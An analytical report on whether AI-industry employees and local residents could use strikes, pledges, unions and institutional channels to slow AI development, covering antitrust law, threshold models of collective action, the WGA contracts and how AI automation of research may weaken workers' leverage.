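A developer can pause training on its own, but agreeing with rivals to pause is legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example. Safety is a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price because it thought price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

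Antitrust law gives employees more freedom to coordinate than their employers. Courts once applied the Sherman Act to unions too, but Congress exempted most ordinary union activity in 1914 and 1932. Engineers at several developers could therefore coordinate strikes over their own working conditions without the same antitrust risk. They could lose the exemption if their unions and employers agreed to limit the industry's output.

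On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit faces a difficult path because *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar statements by several executives may not be enough. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against a joint pause even if they expect to win.

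Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work needn't wait for one. The main argument for a waiver is that a company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Even if all the developers preferred a pause to a race, each would have reason to keep going unless it could rely on the others to pause too. There is a precedent in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president authorize voluntary agreements that give companies a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

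Opponents worry that the leading developers would use the talks to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors, and an American waiver wouldn't bind developers in China. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which discussions the government would tolerate, but it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

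## Deep organizing and mobilizing as routes to collective action

Even where the law protects a refusal, most people won't join unless they expect enough others to join. A group whose members would all like to refuse can therefore keep working because each is waiting for the rest.

### How one person can decide the outcome

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this problem mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person decides that joining is worthwhile. He expected untenured teachers to have higher strike thresholds than tenured ones because their jobs are less secure.

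Suppose ten engineers at an AI developer will each refuse to work on a model once a certain number of colleagues have refused, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The engineer with a threshold of 0 refuses first, then the engineer with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have refused. Now suppose the second engineer has a threshold of 2 instead of 1. The first engineer still refuses, but nobody else does, because each of the others needs at least two colleagues to refuse first.

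In Granovetter's notation, the number refusing at each step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the number who have refused by step t, and F(x) is the number of people whose threshold is x or less. In the first group F(1) is 2, so the refusal spreads. In the second group F(1) is 1, so it stops there.

Nine of the ten engineers are the same in both teams, but a manager might conclude that the first team was furious and the second was content. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a more extreme example. If everyone in a group has a threshold of 1, nobody starts, even though they are all eager to act. In their simulations, a little random behavior often solved this problem. In the cautious team, for example, if one more engineer walked out on impulse, the number refusing would reach two and the rest would follow.

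### Signatures and conditional pledges

A public letter shows people how many of their colleagues agree, which can bring in those who would sign only after many others had. But the first signers take most of the risk, and the employer gets a list of names. Anonymous pledges protect the signers, but colleagues can't tell whether the list includes anyone they trust. As a compromise, an outsider can verify the signers' identities and publish the names only when the total reaches an agreed number.

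In a conditional pledge, people promise to act only if a certain number of others promise too. This would let the cautious team refuse together. If all ten sign, each has nine others, which is enough even for the engineer with a threshold of 9. Nobody has to go second, so the one changed threshold no longer matters.

Some people will break their pledges, however. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but only about 6,000 had moved by 2022. Organizers can allow for this by collecting extra pledges. If a walkout needs 50 people and a fifth of the signers are likely to drop out, it needs 63 pledges.

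### McAlevey's method

Jane McAlevey, an American union organizer who earned her doctorate under Piven, distinguished three ways of seeking change. In advocacy, lawyers, lobbyists and other experts act for people who don't have to take part. Mobilizing brings out people who already agree. Deep organizing builds lasting majority support among people who didn't agree at the start. In Granovetter's terms, mobilizing works with the thresholds people already have, while organizing tries to lower them.

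McAlevey adapted her method from the unions that organized American factories in the 1930s. According to Rutgers' *How Jane McAlevey Transformed the Labor Movement*, organizers first analyze who could grant the workers' demand and what power the workers have over those people. Organizers then map the workplace, recording on wall charts who works where and who supports the campaign.

Next they look for "organic leaders", the people whom colleagues already trust and follow. House and Gray (2026) explain in *Passing the structure test* that these are often not the most enthusiastic activists, who may have few followers. An organic leader tends to be good at the job, liked by management and doubtful about the union at first. Persuading one such person can bring in a whole group, which could close a gap like the one that stopped the cautious engineers.

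Organizers talk to people face to face, one at a time. Portside's *Jane McAlevey’s Vision for the Future of American Labor* describes the conversation as 80% listening and 20% questioning. The organizer finds out what matters most to the person, then asks whether they will put up with the problem alone or act with others. If the person is already doing well, the organizer raises problems they can't solve by themselves. A leading AI researcher, for example, might win a large raise alone but not a veto over military contracts.

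Before a strike, organizers run "structure tests", a series of public actions that each require a little more commitment, such as wearing a button, signing a petition or joining a picket. They count the participants in each department, then concentrate on the departments with the least support. The tests also show hesitant workers how many others are ready before anyone has to risk a job.

McAlevey (2018) argued in *The Strike As the Ultimate Structure Test* that a successful strike in the United States needs at least 90% of the workers, because most workers are easy to replace individually and so depend on numbers. She made an exception for highly skilled workers in powerful positions, so a strike by leading AI researchers might succeed with fewer. But she also warned that skilled workers risk isolation if they fight without their less skilled colleagues.

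### The Los Angeles teachers' strike

A group of teachers who wanted a more active union won control of United Teachers Los Angeles in 2014. In each school they recruited volunteers to talk to their colleagues, aiming for one volunteer for every ten members, as Madeloni reports in *Los Angeles Teachers Strike to Defend Public Schools from the Privatizers*. For a union of 34,000 members, that meant about 3,400 volunteers. Previous campaigns had relied on one person per school.

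In the spring of 2018, a majority of teachers across 950 schools signed a petition supporting the union's demands, according to McAlevey's *In a Historic Move, Los Angeles Educators Vote To Strike*. That August, 81% of members voted on whether to authorize a strike, and 98% of those voters, or about 79% of all members, said yes.

The teachers struck for six days in January 2019 and won class-size limits and more nurses, librarians and counselors. The organizing probably helped them stay united, but the school district also had $1.9 billion in reserves, so it could afford concessions. A company or district with less money might have resisted an equally well organized strike for longer.

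Critics object that the method needs many paid staff and gives them too much control. House and Gray reply that the staff train workers who can then train others, though they agree that the method takes a lot of money and effort. They also warn that a union can adopt McAlevey's vocabulary without giving members a larger role.

### Why some groups keep their activists

The political scientist Hahrie Han studied why some civic associations get more people involved than others. She spent two years comparing six pairs of local chapters from a national environmental association and a national doctors' association. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but the members of one were much more active.

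*What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a review of her book, describes three main differences between more and less active environmental chapters. All three of the more active chapters held events that mixed politics with socializing, such as dinners and bike rides, while none of the less active ones did. The more active chapters also let volunteers help plan events instead of just giving them tasks. Some formed teams with a definite goal and end date, whereas volunteers on standing committees could go months without clear direction.

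Han told Good Authority that the best groups combined organizing with mobilizing. In her field experiments, people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when messages responded to their goals and referred to a shared past. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of chapters, because active members may make a chapter more sociable, not just the reverse. Neither tested whether people would risk their jobs.

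### Protests that come quickly

Piven and Cloward argued that organizers often waste periods of unrest by trying to build organizations when they should be spreading the disruption. Truthout's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* quotes Piven as saying that mass strikes produce unions far more often than unions produce mass strikes.

Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements, call periods of sudden mass protest "moments of the whirlwind". Each begins when a dramatic event forces people to take sides, and it draws in many who have never belonged to any group. In Waging Nonviolence, the Englers give an example from Chicago in 1961. A community organizer who was used to poorly attended civil rights rallies agreed to host the Freedom Riders, activists whom mobs had attacked for challenging segregation on buses. The crowd filled a church gymnasium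 and spilled down the street. His organization then used the excitement to launch a large voter registration drive.

The Englers accept that whirlwinds can't last and that established groups need to be ready to absorb the newcomers. They disagree with McAlevey mainly about where large numbers of participants come from. In her method, organizers know in advance who will take part, while in a whirlwind most participants are strangers to them.

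### Evidence from the teachers' strikes

To decide between these views, researchers would need to compare successful and failed attempts at collective action, recording how much organizing came before each one, how many people took part and whether any gains lasted. The American teachers' strikes of 2018 and 2019 allow a rough comparison, because some followed years of preparation and others spread within weeks. *Combustible Convergence* (McCartin et al., 2020) found very similar patterns in both kinds.

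The 2018 West Virginia teachers' strike seems at first to support the Englers. Teachers in four counties began planning one-day walkouts in January, and by February 22 teachers were on strike statewide. Union leaders recommended accepting the governor's offer of a 5% raise, but the teachers stayed out until the raise became law. New Politics' *Return of the Strike* attributes this and similar walkouts partly to networks outside the official unions.

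When West Virginia's teachers struck in 2018, about 75% of the state's teachers and school staff already belonged to a union, according to American Educator's *Organizing and Mobilizing* (2021). Unions were weaker in the other states where teachers struck that spring, and those strikes won less. A reading group on one of McAlevey's books also reportedly helped to start the West Virginia strike. A teachers' union publishes American Educator, and a handful of states is too few to show that union strength made the difference. Still, these strikes suggest that anger can quickly spread a refusal to cooperate, while existing organization helps people hold out for what they want.

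### Letters, unions and neighbors

Most open letters about AI are a form of mobilizing, because they collect the names of people who already agree. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading developer paused. Well under 1% of Google's workforce signed the 2026 letter against classified military work.

The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 reached McAlevey's 90% threshold within days, without years of organizing. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman was a trigger in the Englers' sense. But the staff wanted the company's work to continue, so their success is weak evidence about how quickly people could unite against their company's main business.

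A recognized union can support deep organizing, but recognition doesn't show that it has happened. Only union members took part in the 98% vote at DeepMind, for example, so organizers still have to win over people who never joined.

Residents' groups often combine deep organizing and mobilizing. A data center proposal can bring people to their first council meeting, where they see how many neighbors share their concern. They can copy a petition or a draft moratorium from the next town, and a victory there may persuade them to try. In *Frances Fox Piven on Polarization as a Tool for Social Change*, Piven told Engler that people join movements only when they think they can win something. Residents also have an easier task than strikers, because they may need a majority on only one day.

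### Organizing inside an AI developer

| Step | What makes it harder | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the workplace | Remote colleagues seldom meet, and secrecy hides what other teams do | A volunteer in each team who keeps its list up to date |
| Finding trusted people | Those with the most influence may be managers or have the most stock to lose | Looking for respected engineers without management duties |
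| Holding conversations | The employer can monitor company devices and messages | Meeting in person away from work |
| Testing support in public | Every test gives managers names | Publishing names only once enough people have signed |
| Refusing to work | High pay makes a stoppage expensive, and nobody sees a remote worker walk out | Savings, job offers elsewhere, a public count of participants |

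Turnover can undo progress at every step. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, about 44% of the campaign's first supporters will have gone after two years. Fast growth can also dilute support. If a company doubled in size and none of the new staff backed the union, support would fall from 80% to 40%.

Employees may also hesitate even if they only suspect that managers are watching. In 2019, Google workers objected to a browser tool that flagged calendar events with more than 100 invitees because they feared it would help managers spot organizing. Google said the tool was meant to reduce calendar spam.

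The way companies organize software work can also discourage workers from cooperating with each other. For *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?*, Thaa interviewed 17 software workers in Germany and Switzerland in 2020 and 2021. They complained that tight deadlines and competition for promotion made it hard to work together, but many cared deeply about whether their products helped people. An organizer could start a conversation about that concern, although engineers at frontier developers may have different ones.

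### Surviving retaliation

Strikers need some way to live without wages. In 2023 the United Auto Workers had a strike fund of $825 million and paid strikers $500 a week. If all of its roughly 146,000 members at the three big Detroit carmakers had struck at once, the fund would have lasted about 11 weeks. The union began by striking only a few plants, which made the money last longer.

In the formula for harm, a strike fund increases T, the length of the refusal, but not s, the share of the work that the target can't replace. Replacing $50 a day in lost pay for each of 1,000 annotators would cost $50,000 a day, which a large union could afford, but the fund would achieve little if the client had already sent the work elsewhere.

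A payment of $500 a week would hardly matter to a well-paid researcher, who may have savings. Researchers might benefit more from a legal defense fund, help with visas or a promise of work from another employer. Colleagues can also agree to refuse to work until the company rehires anyone it fired. Retaliation sometimes strengthens a campaign. Membership of the GlobalLogic raters' union, for example, tripled after the company fired an organizer.

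### Is there enough time?

The Los Angeles teachers struck almost five years after their new leaders took office. AI workers may not have that long to organize if software takes over much of their work, because those who organized too late would have no labor left to withhold.

One reply is that a smaller workplace needs less time. DeepMind's London office of about 1,200 people would need 120 organizers at a ratio of one to ten. If each held one conversation a week, they could reach everyone in ten weeks, though finding and training the organizers would take longer. Money is a smaller obstacle than time. Figures in Phenomenal World (2025) imply a cost of at least $1,000 for each new American union member, or about $1.2 million for an office that size.

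Organizing can also prepare people for a trigger nobody can predict. Han and two colleagues, interviewed by Farrell in 2021, describe immigrant rights groups in Arizona that had organized for a decade before the 2020 election and were ready when it came. An AI accident or an unpopular military contract might give prepared employees a similar opportunity.

Others would act before they had a large majority. *Jane McAlevey's organising model* (Brook, 2022) argues that her 90% rule is too cautious and undervalues unofficial strikes, which can build support even when they start with a minority. McAlevey feared that such strikes would endanger the longer campaign. The threshold model allows for both outcomes. A small strike spreads if the next most willing people need only a few others to go first, and otherwise leaves the strikers exposed. Organizers can get some idea of which is more likely by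 asking those people beforehand.

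## Whether institutional channels weaken or strengthen leverage

Once a group shows that it might withhold cooperation, the other side often offers it an institutional channel, meaning a recognized procedure for pressing demands. This may be an advisory board, a mediator, a public hearing or a bargaining contract. Some scholars think groups lose their leverage by accepting such offers, and others think groups need channels to keep what they win.

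### How channels can drain leverage

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties, which believed in democracy but left most decisions to a few officials. He argued that any large organization needs full-time staff to handle its money, newspapers and negotiations. The staff learn things that ordinary members don't know, so members come to rely on them. The staff also depend on the organization for their salaries and status, so they avoid actions that might destroy it, such as a general strike. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. A union leader who meets regularly with a chief executive may become similarly cautious, because a strike could end the meetings.

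*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick, describes how an institution can absorb outsiders. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams in the South, had promised to work with local people. It ran its farm programs through agricultural colleges allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly served better-off farmers. In return, these allies defended the agency against its opponents.

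Selznick called this process co-optation and distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, outsiders get a visible role but little power. In informal co-optation, an institution gives real influence to people strong enough to threaten it. The Farm Bureau's allies used this kind of influence to change the agency's land policy. Groups that were already powerful gained from joining, so Selznick's study doesn't show that everyone who joins an institution loses.

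Piven and Cloward were more pessimistic about poor people's organizations. One of their examples in *Poor People's Movements* is the National Welfare Rights Organization, whose leaders concentrated on recruiting members and later on lobbying. Piven and Cloward had wanted them to spread unrest and get as many people as possible to claim benefits. Membership peaked at about 22,000 in 1969, and the organization was bankrupt by 1975. Piven and Cloward argued that officials had listened to its leaders only because they feared disorder, and lost interest when it stopped.

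Talks can also weaken a group by delaying its action. If a union postpones a strike for mediation, the company can use the time to build up inventory. In the earlier chip-plant example, five more days' worth of chips would cut the harm from the strike by a third.

An agreement may require a group to give up its main source of leverage. After sit-down strikers forced General Motors to recognize the United Auto Workers in February 1937, workers held about 170 more sit-downs at the company by June. The union had promised to prevent unauthorized stoppages, so its officials had to help end the sit-downs.

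The other side can also divide a coalition by making separate deals. In the earlier example of ten suppliers, a buyer that won back two of the three who refused would lose almost no output.

### How channels can build leverage

Without recognition, workers may have to prove before every dispute that their leaders speak for them. A recognized union can skip that step and focus on the demand itself. Legal rights can also make organizing easier, as Britain's new right of access to workplaces does.

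Duties to disclose information also strengthen workers' leverage. A union with access to a company's accounts doesn't have to strike to find out how much the company could afford. Early notice of a new technology gives workers time to respond before the company has spent too much to change course.

A binding agreement protects a concession after the pressure that won it has ended. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons was only a company policy, and Google removed it in 2025. If the promise had been part of an enforceable contract, employees could have gone to an arbitrator or a court instead of starting a new campaign.

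Some channels also provide a lawful way to escalate. A strike ballot shows hesitant workers how many colleagues are ready to act and gives the employer a reason to settle before a known date. Between disputes, an organization can keep its membership lists, trained negotiators and strike fund.

Legal gains can outlast the movement that won them. Fred Block notes in his Logos review that the constitutional amendments passed after the American Civil War became invaluable to the civil rights movement almost a century later, although Southern states had reversed most of the earlier gains.

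### Comparisons between groups

Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups provides some evidence for both views. Opponents came to accept 25 of the groups as legitimate spokesmen, and 20 of those also won new advantages, compared with only 6 of the other 28. The remaining five accepted groups won nothing else, which Gamson classed as co-optation, so it was a real danger but not the usual result of recognition. These figures don't prove that recognition caused the gains, because strong groups may have been more likely to win both.

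Research on unions suggests that oligarchy isn't inevitable. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman described an American printers' union whose two internal parties regularly replaced each other in office. Voss and Sherman (2000) found that some long-established local unions in California had returned to confrontational tactics, often after a crisis and with the help of activists from other movements. But both studies focused on exceptions to Michels's rule, so they don't show how common the exceptions are.

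Jenkins and Eckert (1986) found evidence closer to Piven and Cloward's view. Foundations gave money to the American civil rights movement mostly in response to protest, but much of it went to professional organizations instead of grassroots groups, so the people who had protested weren't always the ones who benefited.

### Corporate ethics boards

DeepMind's founders tried to secure a permanent check on their company when they sold it to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, they turned down an offer from Facebook for twice as much money, partly because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't guarantee oversight by an independent ethics board. Google agreed to such a board and to a ban on military use. The board, whose members included Google's cofounder Larry Page and the philosopher Toby Ord, met only once, in 2015.

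The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when Google was competing with another bidder. Once Google owned the company, it could lose interest in the board with little consequence. The founders' attempt to break away in 2017 won them higher pay but didn't revive the board. The board apparently had no power to call its own meetings or stop a project.

Google publicly announced its next attempt on March 26, 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight outside experts who would meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition. Google chose the members and promised only to consider their views.

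Nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James from the company's council over her views on transgender people and immigrants (Common Dreams, 2019). James was president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Some employees also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

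The council was useful to Google only if people respected it, so employees and members could damage it by withholding their approval. But the protesters won no say in what replaced it. Google said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

In 2022 a majority of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board couldn't bind Axon, but its members had reputations outside the company and could leave without losing their main jobs.

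### The Hollywood writers' contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) had a much stronger channel, because it could strike when its contract expired. Before the 2023 strike, it proposed that on projects covered by the contract, AI couldn't write or rewrite scripts, companies couldn't use AI output as source material, and nobody could train AI on writers' work. The studios rejected all three limits and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to a WGA chart (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the studios preferred to leave AI until the next negotiations in 2026.

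About 11,500 writers struck for 148 days, and actors joined them in July, which stopped most American film and scripted television production. In August the studios published their latest offer. According to Fortune (2023), the guild accused the studios of trying to make members fight over which parts to accept, but the writers stayed on strike.

The final contract included meetings at least twice a year, but also rules that the guild could enforce through arbitration. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's pay and credit. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and can't require them to use AI. The contract didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they owned. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training was illegal or broke the contract.

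The same companies refused these terms in May and accepted most of them in September, which is good evidence that the strike mattered. The guild valued the studios' last offer before the strike at $86 million a year and the final contract at $233 million. But writers also needed the institutional channel, because without a contract each of them would have had to bargain over AI alone.

In March 2026 John August, a negotiator for the Writers Guild of America (WGA), said the AI protections had held up and studios weren't trying to replace writers with AI (quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*). The guild now wanted payment whenever a studio licensed scripts to train AI. The two sides reached a deal on April 4 after only three weeks of talks.

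The new contract keeps the 2023 rules but doesn't guarantee payment for training. Under the agreement published by the WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild if it sells an outside company a license to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' work. If the guild asks, the studio must meet with it to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". Studios don't have to give notice of free licenses, licenses to affiliated companies or systems they keep for themselves. The guild has no right to block a license.

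Writers were in a weaker position than in 2023. Their health fund was running short of money, and 1,319 television writing jobs had disappeared between 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. The studios also argued that licensing was not yet a real business, since Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI had collapsed.

The WGA got a projected $280 million in new health contributions from the companies. In return, it accepted higher costs for members and a contract that lasts four years instead of three. The WGA (2026) announced that members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456.

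The longer contract delays the guild's next chance to strike over AI until 2030. If licensing becomes profitable in 2027, the guild will learn about many of the deals but may have little power to demand a share. The studios could also use the four-year term as a precedent in their talks with the actors' union. The writers gave up some future leverage over AI for health coverage they needed now, which may have been sensible.

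### Community benefit agreements

In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises local people benefits such as jobs, parks or money, and they agree to support the project or at least not to fight it. A well-known early example is the 2001 agreement for a district around the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles. The developer needed city approval and wanted it before a new mayor took office. A coalition of residents and unions won commitments on local hiring, affordable housing and parks in exchange for promising not to oppose the project.

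The 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn worked less well. Several groups that signed it had received money from the developer, and many of the project's opponents had no part in the talks. The developer never hired the independent monitor the agreement required. A company that can choose which neighbors to bargain with can claim community support without winning over its critics.

Data center developers have begun to make similar deals. In 2025 the city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated one that covered energy, water and noise at two sites. Officials said zoning already allowed data centers there, so the city had limited power to refuse. Saline Township, Michigan, gave up its refusal to rezone when it settled a lawsuit over that decision. In return, it got about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation, which is less than 0.1% of the project's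 reported $16 billion value.

Promised benefits can also be hard to check. The AI Now Institute criticizes companies for job forecasts that often don't separate permanent jobs from temporary construction work. An agreement that specified the number of permanent jobs and set a penalty for falling short would be easier to enforce.

Residents may do better by using a channel that can stop a project than by negotiating a benefit agreement. The AI Now Institute credits local activism with pauses on data centers in the Netherlands and Chile. In Chile, an environmental court partly reversed the permit for a Google data center in 2024, and the company said it would start again with a design that needed less water. A benefit agreement signed before that ruling might have brought residents some money but left the original cooling system in place.

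### Works councils and worker directors

Employees in Germany can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, works councils that have to assess an AI system have also had the right to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

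Works councils can't call strikes, but they have a similar power on these subjects because the employer can't lawfully go ahead without them. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) studied call centers in Germany and Norway and found that worker representatives had used their legal rights to negotiate limits on algorithmic monitoring. These were case studies of well-organized workplaces, so other works councils may achieve less.

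The right is also narrow. In 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT through employees' own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed. A works council at an AI developer could restrict how managers monitored researchers, but it would have no general right to decide which models the company trained or sold.

Worker directors can discuss those larger decisions, but they seldom control them. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers usually fill half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Smaller companies often reserve a third of the seats for workers.

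*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) tested the effect of the one-third rule. A 1994 reform had removed the requirement for newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. The paper compared companies formed shortly before and after the change and found that worker directors had no clear effect on wages and somewhat increased investment. This is stronger causal evidence than the case studies of ethics boards or benefit agreements. It suggests that a minority of seats gives workers little power over pay, but the paper didn't test whether workers could influence a company's technology.

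### When a channel helps

Nobody has systematically compared institutional channels across the AI industry, and companies keep much of what happens in them secret. The cases can suggest which features matter, but not how much each one contributes.

| Channel | Could the group still refuse? | Was the result binding? | Who chose the representatives? | What could they discuss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
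| Google's 2019 council | Members could resign | No | Google | Ethical issues in Google's AI |
| Writers' talks, 2023 | Yes, they were on strike | Yes | Guild members and their elected leaders | Use of AI in writing, with training left open |
| Writers' AI meetings since 2026 | Generally not by striking before 2030 | No, apart from the duties to notify and meet | The guild | Studios' use of AI and some licenses |
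| Saline Township settlement | No | Yes | Voters elected the board | Payments and conditions for the site |
| German works council | Yes, on monitoring technology | Yes, on that subject | Employees | Technology at work, not the company's products |

The power to refuse seems to matter most. It can take the form of a strike, a legal right to withhold consent or a resignation that embarrasses the company. Representatives without such power can still persuade, but the other side loses little by ignoring them. A binding result also matters, though a group can bind itself to a bad bargain, as opponents of the data center in Saline Township might argue.

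Samsung's unions kept up their strike threat until the evening before the deadline, and mediation produced a binding agreement on bonuses. Mediation therefore helped them use their leverage. But the deal favored chip workers so heavily that it split the largest union, and nobody in the talks bargained over how customers used the chips.

DeepMind's recognition talks helped employees less. Google's military contracts stayed in force during the months of talks, so the delay did the company little harm. But the unions could still apply for a ballot, and Steinhorn reports that organizers hope more than half of the London office will vote. A strong turnout would show employees how much support they have, though recognition wouldn't oblige Google to bargain over its contracts.

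When residents vote on data centers directly, companies have no small group of representatives to win over. But some of the November 2026 votes gave residents little leverage because the votes were nonbinding or came after developers had their permits.

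## How automation changes human leverage

A union that wins a good contract by threatening to strike may win much less next time if a machine can do its members' work by then. The employer doesn't have to use the machine. In the earlier chip-plant example, a strike cost the company $30 million a day once its stock ran out. Suppose the company also had a control system that could do the crew's work at an extra cost of $2 million a day. It might never switch the system on, because the crew is cheaper. But a strike could cost it no more than $2 million a day, so the company would have no reason to concede more than that to avoid one.

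In the formula for harm, the daily loss L × s becomes

min(L × s, c)

where c is the daily cost of using the substitute, including any mistakes it makes. The harm from the 20-day strike falls from $450 million to $30 million, not much more than the $20 million in wages that the strikers give up.

This assumes that the substitute works at short notice. A system that has never run a whole plant may fail when managers need it, and someone has to maintain it in the meantime. If managers trust it too much, they may provoke a strike they could have settled cheaply.

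### How far AI has replaced researchers

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure measures the amount of code rather than its importance, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that counting lines overstates productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But when the company polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

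Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, but did none of it fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D") reports that Anthropic calculated the figure from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July records. Claude investigated how staff had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings may therefore contain errors that a human judge would have caught. They also don't show whether the company could do without the people who supervised the work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such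 figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

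A model with a 27-hour time horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its standard tasks are self-contained, and that the people it times are more like new hires than staff who know the project. Models do worse when the goal is vague. In the November tests, METR staff judged that none of the model-designed evaluations were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with companies' own data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

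METR also spent several months studying Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

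On this evidence, Anthropic still needs its researchers, but perhaps not for long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. At that point, a strike by its human researchers would do the company little harm. The forecasters expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance before 2029, so their forecasts can change quickly.

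### Chip design, plants and building sites

AI already does some parts of chip design. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips. In 2025 it also adopted a simpler circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, after engineers had checked that it worked. Using AI to design a whole chip is still at the demonstration stage. In March 2026 the startup Verkor reported that its agent had designed a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. Verkor tested the processor in simulation, where it performed similarly to a cheap laptop chip from about 2011. A leading AI chip is far more complex, and a mistake that reaches the factory can cause months of delay.

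Chip plants still need technicians to repair their machines. Samsung plans to make its factories "AI-driven" by 2030, using software agents and eventually humanoid robots. This is still a target and doesn't yet replace technicians, but the 2026 strike threat gave Samsung another reason to pursue it.

Contractors can already buy robots that drill holes in ceilings or print a floor plan onto concrete. In 2025 the startup Bedrock Robotics tested self-driving excavators on a large site, with operators still in the cabs. None of these machines can wire a data center. Builders reduce their need for electricians on site mainly by having other workers assemble electrical equipment in factories. This may weaken a local union, but the work still depends on people.

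### When the last human steps matter more

Automating most of a job can increase the leverage of the people who do the rest. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the slowest remaining part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

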